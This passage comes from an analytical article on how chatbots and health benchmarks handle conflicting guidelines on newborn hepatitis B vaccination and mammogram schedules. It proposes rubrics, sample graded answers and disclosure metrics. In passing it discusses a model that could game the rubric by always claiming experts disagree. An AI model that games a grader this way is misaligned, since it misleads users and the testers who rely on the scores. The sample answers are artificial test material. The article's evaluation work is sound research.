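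The rule doesn't guarantee a consistent federal answer. The CDC's restored schedule and the August order are both official, but they differ on whether every newborn should get the hepatitis B vaccine, so the assistant could cite a government page for either answer. It could also disclose the dispute without breaking the rule, because a report from the Congressional Research Service, which is part of the government, describes the societies' rival schedules. Whether parents hear about those schedules depends on which pages the assistant retrieves and what its designers told it to do with them.

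Kennedy said on the day of the launch that AI could give patients a better-informed second opinion than any doctor. An assistant that answers from the CDC's pages does not give a second opinion to patients whose first came from the CDC.

A low disclosure rate on America.gov would be poor evidence about the underlying models. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the chatbot was developed with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. Putting the same questions to those two with open web search would give some idea of how much the source rule matters. The product also changes quickly, so Gounder's results may not hold for later versions. It contradicted Trump about the 2020 election at first and then stopped answering certain political questions, according to *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026).

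There appear to be no published tests of how general chatbots handle the two schedules. In October, *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) described an informal check of whether ChatGPT would give evidence-based answers or support vaccine scepticism. Both schedules recommend vaccinating every child against measles, but the August order opens a dispute over how to give the vaccine, because it calls for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots once manufacturers offer them.

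PJ Media's *ChatGPT vs Newborn Hepatitis B Vaccine Skeptics* (2026), an opinion column, prints an exchange that bears more directly on the conflict between the schedules. The user asked why a baby shouldn't skip the birth dose if the mother had tested negative. ChatGPT replied that testing alone didn't justify skipping the dose, partly because tests can be wrong. It kept to the AAP's position even though the question leaned toward skipping the dose, but one exchange can't show how often it would do so.

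### When the answer key changes

The CDC is an obvious source of answer keys for vaccine questions because its schedule was for decades the nearest thing to a national standard. A model that always answered "every newborn should get the hepatitis B vaccine", and a key that marked this answer correct, would have agreed with the CDC until December 16, 2025, disagreed with it for the next three months, and agreed with it again once the agency restored its old schedule.

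The effect on a total score can be large. The January schedule left nine recommendations unchanged and changed eight, though the change for RSV was only in its label. Suppose an answer key has one question for each of the 17 recommendations, and a model always gives the advice in force in January 2025.

| Version of the CDC schedule used as the key | Model's score |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 17 of 17 (100%) |
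| January 2026 | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Restored in March 2026 | 16 or 17 of 17 (94% or 100%), depending on COVID-19 |

An answer key based partly on the CDC and partly on the AAP or state health departments would have contradicted itself if it had been updated in January 2026. The correct answer would have been a hepatitis B birth dose for all infants on one item and an individual decision about that dose on another.

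The newest CDC schedule isn't the one in force, so the usual remedy for outdated guidelines, replacing the old version with the newest, doesn't work here. A tester has to record the date of each schedule used for the answer key and whether it is in force. Testers also need to count separately the errors that stem from a training cutoff before the March ruling.

Web search won't necessarily fix those errors. Hep Free NYC's *HepB Vaccination Recommendations* (2026), written 12 days before the ruling, presents the changed advice as current. When the mother had tested negative, the federal text left the birth dose to parents and clinicians, and suggested that babies who didn't get it start no earlier than two months. The page's plain-language version turns that minimum age into an instruction to start at two months. In October, seven months after the court suspended the guidelines, the headline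 of Greenwood's *Hepatitis B Cases Could Surge Under New Vaccine Guidelines, Study Finds* (2026), about the simulation study, still called them new.

### One question: the hepatitis B dose at birth

A usable question about the hepatitis B vaccine at birth has to include the mother's test result, because the January schedule changed the advice only for babies whose mothers had tested negative. One question on which the schedules disagree is "I'm due next week and my hepatitis B test was negative. Should my baby get the vaccine at birth?" The same question from a mother who tested positive makes a good control, because the schedules agree on the answer.

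These are possible answers in December 2026.

| Code | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Named one-body answer | "Yes. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends the vaccine at birth for every baby." |
| Unnamed one-body answer | "As your test was negative, this is a decision for you and your doctor. If you skip the birth dose, start at two months or later." |
| Bare mention | "Guidelines on the birth dose vary, so ask your pediatrician." |
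| Disclosure | "The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends the vaccine at birth for every baby, and I'd follow that. The CDC's current schedule agrees. In December 2025 the CDC had left the choice to parents whose test was negative, with a first dose at two months or later for babies who skipped the one at birth. A court has suspended that change, but the administration still supports it and is appealing. American medical organisations overwhelmingly back the birth dose." |

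The second answer still fits the August order but follows advice that the CDC has withdrawn, and a coder should record both facts. The statement "The CDC no longer recommends the birth dose for all babies" is now wrong, though it was correct in February.

The question isn't strictly discordant at the moment, because the two published schedules agree. A model that answers "Yes, the AAP and the CDC both recommend it" is accurate, and a tester shouldn't mark it as hiding a conflict. But a parent who gets only that answer may be surprised by the next news report. It is fairest to score such questions separately and give credit for explaining that one side's advice is suspended. From January 26 to March 16, the ordinary rule for discordant guidelines would have applied.

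### Whether this is a disagreement between experts

Many doctors would object if a model were rewarded for setting the vaccine schedules side by side, as it would be for the four mammogram guidelines. They would say that the vaccine dispute is between an agency's leadership and the medical profession, and that "experts disagree" would give a few officials' view the same standing as that of nearly every relevant medical society. Sean O'Leary, who chairs the AAP's committee on infectious diseases, said in January that "we have to ignore everything about vaccines" coming from the federal government.

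It is more useful to ask how a body reached its advice, and whether independent experts looking at the same population agree with it, than to ask whether the body is linked to government. A government link can't decide the matter, since the health secretary appoints the USPSTF's members too. The mammogram guidelines do well on both questions, because each rests on a review of trials, models or earlier guidelines and is followed by many American doctors. The January vaccine schedule does badly on both, because federal officials bypassed the usual committee, used little American evidence and won no endorsement from a medical organisation. If the USPSTF's new members change its advice on mammograms, a tester should ask the same questions about that change.

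The objection is weaker for some vaccines than for others. Scientists wrote the federal assessment, and some other rich countries don't give all of these vaccines routinely. The Nordic countries have made different choices on rotavirus, which suggests that competent national bodies can disagree about it. A model could accurately tell a parent that countries differ on rotavirus and that American pediatricians recommend the vaccine for every child. It would mislead an American parent far more by saying that experts are split on the hepatitis B birth dose.

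Chatbot answers should still include the federal position, because parents hear about it elsewhere. A clinician writing for Decera Clinical describes families who have heard that "recommendations have changed" and that the baby no longer needs the shot. If a chatbot mentions only the AAP's schedule, these parents can't tell whether its answer takes the federal advice into account. The CDC's schedule also affects insurance coverage and which vaccines pharmacists may give, because federal and state laws on these matters refer to it or to ACIP's recommendations.

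An answer can disclose the disagreement without giving each side equal weight. The clinician tells parents that the birth dose is being ordered, then asks what questions they have and explains the reasons. The sample disclosure above also recommends the dose while reporting who disagrees, how much support each side has and what the court did. A rubric can penalise false balance separately. Hearing about the dispute still risks leading some parents to delay a vaccine they would otherwise have accepted. Finding out how many would require a trial with parents rather than another test of chatbots.

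## Writing a grading rubric that rewards disclosure

Developers use rubrics to train language models as well as to test them, so a flaw in a rubric can affect the answers users read. Suppose a rubric gives full marks for the USPSTF's advice, "have a mammogram every two years," and nothing extra for naming the bodies that advise something else. Training on that rubric will teach a model to give only the USPSTF's advice.

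### How marks shape a model

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a grader gives each one a score called a reward, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A program can often check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't check most health advice, so developers often use a reward model, a second model trained on people's ratings to predict how much they would like an answer. A reward model learns its raters' preferences without anyone writing them down. If the raters liked short, confident advice, it will probably give a low score to an answer that sets out four positions.

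A rubric breaks the grading standard into explicit criteria. An LLM rater checks the answer against each one, and the points become the reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes rubrics both as a substitute for automatic checks and as an addition to them, and cites a study in which combining the two worked better than either alone. Both can be used to grade advice on mammograms. A program can check an answer's account of the ACR's schedule against a stored list, and a rubric can cover what the program can't check, such as whether the answer would help a woman choose.

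A rubric can favour one body's advice without anyone intending it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, to make up for a shortage of expert-written rubrics in medicine. The models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question from a reference answer and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. If the reference answer for a woman of 42 contained only the USPSTF's schedule, the rubric would probably make "every two years" essential and might list "every year" as a pitfall. Training would then steer the model away from the ACR's advice, although no doctor had judged it wrong. A developer can prevent this by putting all four positions in the reference answer.

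Even a rubric that accepts any recognised body's advice discourages disclosure. An answer that reports one body's position gets the same marks as an answer that reports them all, but the fuller answer is longer and contains three more positions that the model could get wrong. Any penalty for length or errors therefore favours the answer that reports only one.

### A rubric for the mammogram question

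This rubric grades answers to a 42-year-old woman at average risk who asks, "Should I have mammograms, and if so how often?" The weights are a proposal, and another tester could reasonably choose different ones.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that guideline bodies disagree about women in their forties | 3 |
| Names each body and gives its current advice correctly (USPSTF, ACR, ACS, ACP) | 1 each, 4 in all |
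| Says why they disagree: the benefit at this age is small and uncertain, and they weigh it differently against the harms | 4 |
| Applies the advice to a woman of 42 at average risk and says what would change it | 3 |
| Gives the size of the benefit and of at least one harm | 3 |
| Suggests an option, or says which option suits which preference | 3 |

An answer loses 4 points if it implies that the bodies agree, and 2 points for each body whose advice it gets wrong. Without the second deduction, a model could guess at no cost. With it, stating a position that is right with probability *q* earns on average

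$$q - 2(1-q) = 3q - 2$$

points, so it pays to state a body's position only when the model is right more than two-thirds of the time.

Here are three answers to mark.

- **Answer 1:** "At 42 and at average risk, you should have a mammogram every two years, as the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends. That would change if you had a BRCA gene variant."
- **Answer 2:** "Guideline bodies disagree about women in their forties. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from 40, and the American College of Radiology recommends one every year. The American Cancer Society makes yearly mammograms optional until 45. The American College of Physicians advises discussing it with a doctor and, if you want screening, going every two years. They disagree because the benefit at this age is small and uncertain, and they weigh it differently against false alarms."
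- **Answer 3:** All of answer 2, followed by: "You are at average risk, so all four sets of advice apply to you, though a BRCA gene variant would change that. Among 1,000 women screened every two years, starting at 40 instead of 50 prevents about one death from breast cancer and causes about 500 more false alarms. If you would rather have a false alarm than risk a late diagnosis, start now. Going every two years causes fewer false alarms than going every year. If false alarms would trouble you more, it is reasonable to wait."

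| Criterion | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies disagree | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Each body's advice | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Why they disagree | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Her situation | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Size of benefit and harm | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Help with the choice | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total out of 20** | **7** | **11** | **20** |

Answer 2 fully discloses the disagreement but gives the woman no way to choose among the four schedules. It would get the same code as answer 3 on the coding scheme for disclosure, so the last three criteria are meant to separate the two.

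Answer 2 arguably deserves more points than answer 1 because it gives her four positions to take to her doctor, while nothing in answer 1 suggests there is anything to ask about. But answer 1 at least gives her a plan, so a tester who is unconvinced could move two points from the explanation to the help with the choice. Answers 1 and 2 would then tie at 9, and answer 3 would still get full marks.

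The effect on training depends on which answers the model already produces. *Rubrics as Rewards* used a method called GRPO, which compares each answer's mark with the average for several answers to the same question and makes those above the average more likely. The average of these three marks is 12.7, so training would favour answer 3 and discourage the other two. If the model had written only answers like 1 and 2, the average would be 9 and training would favour answer 2, even though it is unhelpful. If the key instead gave 20 points for recommending a mammogram every two years and nothing for any other reply, only answer 1 would score, and training would discourage both answers that disclose the disagreement.

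The total can also hide a failure to disclose. An answer that never mentions a second body can still earn 10 points by stating one position correctly, addressing her situation, giving the figures and making a suggestion, so the tester should report the disclosure code next to the total.

Criteria that state a checkable fact are easier to mark consistently than criteria such as "explains the disagreement fairly". Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed more when marking criteria that relied on value judgements, but the wording of the criteria explained only about 1% of the variation.

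### Settled questions as controls

A model could learn to score well on this rubric by reporting a dispute every time. Including settled questions in the test would expose this, but they need their own rubric. For a woman of 52 at average risk who asks whether she should have mammograms at all, the tester could give 10 points for a clear yes, 4 for saying that the major guideline bodies agree, 3 for applying the advice to her, and 3 for stating the size of the benefit and harms. An answer would lose 10 points for saying that the bodies disagree about whether she should be screened, but none for saying that they differ on how often, because that is true.

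Two rates summarise the results across a whole test:

$$D = \frac{\text{answers that disclose the disagreement}}{\text{all answers to discordant questions}}$$

$$F = \frac{\text{answers that claim a disagreement}}{\text{all answers to settled questions}}$$

*D* is the disclosure rate and *F* is the false-conflict rate. The difference, *D* − *F*, measures how well a model distinguishes real disputes from imaginary ones.

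| Model's habit | Disclosure rate | False-conflict rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentions disagreement | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always says "experts disagree" and stops there | 0% | 100% | −100 |
| Always sets out rival positions, inventing them if necessary | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Sets out rival positions at random, half the time | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Usually discloses real disputes and rarely invents one | 80% | 5% | 75 |

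Suppose a model claims a disagreement in a share *p* of its answers, whatever the user asks. Its false-conflict rate is *p*, and its disclosure rate is at most *p*, because claims that don't say who advises what don't count as disclosure. Its score, the disclosure rate minus the false-conflict rate, therefore can't be above zero.

A single accuracy score can reward a model for setting out rival positions on every question. In a test with 90 discordant questions and 10 settled ones, such a model would score 90%, even though the difference between its rates of setting out rival positions on the two kinds of question would be zero.

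The tester should publish both rates as well as the difference. A model with rates of 100% and 40% has the same difference as one with 60% and 0%, but the first would give some pregnant women the false impression that experts are split on syphilis screening, while the second would leave some women of 42 unaware of the dispute over mammograms. Small tests also give rough results. With 50 questions of each kind and one answer to each, the 75-point difference in the last row would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

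### How HealthBench treats uncertainty

The best-known health rubrics come from OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the company developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. It groups 5,000 health conversations into seven themes and grades answers on five aspects of quality. Physicians wrote the criteria, which each add or subtract up to 10 points, and GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets them. Worst-case performance on the benchmark was about a third lower than the average, so average scores can conceal unreliable behaviour.

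OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading with physicians' on 34 criteria that physicians had agreed were important, using 60,896 yes-or-no judgements of models' answers by 186 physicians. GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians was 0.709, where 1 is perfect, and physicians' agreement with each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the model matched doctors about as well as doctors matched each other. GPT-4.1 can therefore reasonably stand in for one physician, but it can't settle what physicians dispute.

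Borgohain and Mariathas found from these judgements that physicians disagree more when context is missing, but not when the medicine is uncertain.

| Kind of conversation | Cases where physicians' verdicts split |
|---|---|
| Missing information or unclear wording | 28.0% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |

This is encouraging for a disclosure rubric, but the evidence is indirect because the physicians weren't marking whether answers disclosed a conflict between guideline bodies. About 94% of the cases also had only two markers, so when they disagreed, there was no way to tell which view was unusual. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest keeping the full spread of verdicts, which would distinguish a model that is wrong from one that sides with a minority of physicians.

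The HealthBench criteria closest to disclosure are the ones on hedging, but an answer can hedge well without mentioning that guideline bodies disagree. "The benefit of mammograms in your forties is uncertain" conveys the state of the evidence but doesn't tell a woman that the ACR recommends one every year.

OpenAI has since expanded the physicians' role. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they have reviewed more than 700,000 sample answers and that their comments become rubrics. The aims include "explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence". OpenAI wants answers to be accurate, safe, clear, complete, suitably cautious and useful, but this list doesn't mention conflicts between guidelines. A physician could mark an answer that gives only the USPSTF's advice as incomplete because it omits another guideline body, or could accept it as complete. OpenAI describes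 the rubrics as a way to measure and improve answers, but doesn't say whether they serve directly as rewards in training.

#### Recent scores

The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) cover the original HealthBench and three variants. HealthBench Hard is a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, Consensus uses the criteria that physicians agreed on, and Professional tests answers to clinicians. All scores are out of 100 and adjusted for length.

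| Benchmark | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 49.6 | 51.4 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 20.2 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 32.9 | 38.4 | 44.1 | 54.0 |

HealthBench scores for the newer GPT-6 Astra need to be read with care. OpenAI revised them on September 22 because it had set up the original evaluations incorrectly, according to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

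These totals don't show how often a model discloses a disagreement. On HealthBench Consensus, all four models score within a point of each other and close to the maximum, so an improvement in one behaviour could barely raise the total. The other three totals have room to rise, but the points for any one behaviour are too few among hundreds of others to make a noticeable difference.

The length adjustment matters more for disclosure. Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points on HealthBench for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.6 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant with the adjustment and 1.2 points higher without it, so two-thirds of the gain came from shorter answers.

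Answer 3 in the worked example is about 800 characters longer than answer 1, so it would lose nearly 5 points at this rate. It would still win easily under the mammogram rubric, where it leads by 13 points out of 20, or 65 out of 100. Under a rubric that accepted either answer, it would score nearly 5 points below answer 1 because of its length. A length penalty is reasonable, because few people want a long answer about mammograms, but it makes explicit credit for disclosure more important.

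A high score also doesn't mean that an answer resembles what a careful doctor would write. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that on HealthBench Professional, answers written by physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1. Either the model's answers were better or the rubrics give points for material that physicians leave out. Giving points for such material isn't necessarily a fault when grading disclosure, since physicians may also leave out the guidelines they don't follow.

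### What to train a model to do

A model can reflect disagreement in more than one way, and the choice would make a big difference to the 42-year-old woman. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* takes three ways from earlier research on training models to accommodate different values. "Overton" pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. "Steerable" pluralism means adapting to a perspective when the user asks for it. "Distributional" pluralism means giving different answers in the same proportions as some population would.

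Distributional training suits a model that simulates opinion surveys, but it would serve this woman badly. If 60% of doctors favoured yearly mammograms and 40% favoured one every two years, the model would recommend yearly screening to six women in ten and two-yearly screening to the rest, and none would learn that there was a choice. Steerable training helps a woman who already knows what she wants, such as the fewest possible false alarms. The mammogram rubric first rewards the Overton kind, by giving points for the four positions, and then gives points for connecting them to her preferences.

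Current models may already do part of this. The same study used 50 clinical dilemmas, and on 24 of them no more than 70% of the 25 participating physicians chose the same option. The models often acknowledged values on both sides before making a recommendation. So a model can recognise another side and still give definite advice, as a good answer about mammograms might. But the study forced a choice between two options and concerned values such as patient autonomy. A model that acknowledges autonomy might still not tell a woman that the ACR and the USPSTF recommend different intervals.

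### Whether hearing about conflict does harm

Disclosure could backfire if women who hear that experts disagree stop trusting them or put off deciding. This concern is broader than the complaint that many-sided answers obscure clear advice, because the harm could spread to advice everyone agrees on. *Conflictive Uncertainty*, a paper on why people dislike conflicting information, lists mammography among the subjects where such information is common. Using vaccines as its example, it warns that conflicting messages from apparently credible sources can cause confusion and reduce trust.

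Research on nutrition partly supports the worry. For *Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash among consumers*, Vijaykumar, McNeill and Simpson (2021) surveyed 676 people in the UK. Those who had seen more conflicting advice on television and in online news were more confused. Conflicting advice from health professionals was associated with more "backlash", meaning negative feelings about nutrition advice and research, whereas conflicting advice from social media and health websites was associated with less. A chatbot resembles a health website in some ways and a professional in others, so we can't predict from the survey which reaction it would provoke. Because the survey questioned people only once, it also can't rule out that those who already distrusted nutrition advice were quicker to notice contradictions.

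The history of mammography suggests that hiding disagreement has drawbacks too. In 2009 the USPSTF stopped recommending routine mammograms for women in their forties and drew heavy criticism. *Against conventional wisdom* suggests that people objected less to the evidence than to the break with a simple message they had heard for years. If that is right, a woman whose chatbot has always given her one schedule as fact will be less prepared when a doctor recommends another or a guideline changes. The episode can't establish this, since other bodies were attacking the new advice at the same time.

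*Conflicting health information*, a review, reports that about 50% to 75% of patients perceive conflicting information about cancer screening guidelines. A chatbot that gives them one body's advice doesn't remove the confusion and may add to it. Other patients don't know about the conflict. In *Awareness of and reactions to mammography controversy among immigrant women*, Nagler, Lueck and Gray (2016) held six focus groups with 53 Somali, Latina and Hmong women aged 35 to 55 in an American city. Few had heard of the controversy, although they said they paid attention to health information. Such women might first learn of it from a chatbot, so the wording of its answer matters most for them.

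A randomised trial gives stronger evidence about how women react to unwelcome messages about screening. *Effect of Messaging on Support for Breast Cancer Screening Cessation* tested messages about stopping mammograms on about 3,050 older American women, divided into four groups. Between 4.0% and 8.3% of each group felt extremely worried afterwards, and between 11.8% and 14.1% felt extremely annoyed. On average, the women who read about stopping disagreed that the message discouraged them from having mammograms. Most women, then, can read a challenge to familiar advice without much distress. But the messages presented only one position, and the women were older than 42, so the trial doesn't show how a younger woman would react to four bodies that contradict each other.

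Informed choice is a reason to disclose the disagreement even when disclosure has drawbacks. At 42, the ACS and the ACP leave the decision to the woman, and she can't make it if she doesn't know she has one. An answer that gives only one body's advice in effect decides for her, using that body's view of how many false alarms are worth one life saved. If disclosure leaves her somewhat confused, that is a reason to explain the choice better. But this argument assumes that she can use the information, and answer 2 gives her little to use. It also provides no reason to invent a second side on a settled question. Where one side of a dispute has little expert support, as with the federal vaccine changes, the answer should include that fact.

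The argument is stronger for language models because they reach more people. A doctor who always recommends the ACR's schedule influences one practice, and patients elsewhere will meet doctors who prefer the USPSTF's. By OpenAI's count, more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* warns that a single model used unchecked would spread its values across all of its patients. A model that gave only one body's advice on mammograms would spread that panel's judgement in the same way, and a rubric that accepted such answers would reinforce the habit.

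None of these studies of the public involved a chatbot, which differs from a news story in ways that could matter. A chatbot user has asked the question, can ask what a false alarm involves, and can say which outcome worries her more. That might reduce confusion, but an answer addressed to her might also carry more authority than a headline. Researchers could settle much of this by randomly giving 42-year-old women one of the three sample answers, letting them ask follow-up questions, and measuring what they understood, whom they trusted and what they chose. They should also test whether the women became less willing to follow settled advice, because the mammogram rubric would not detect that harm.
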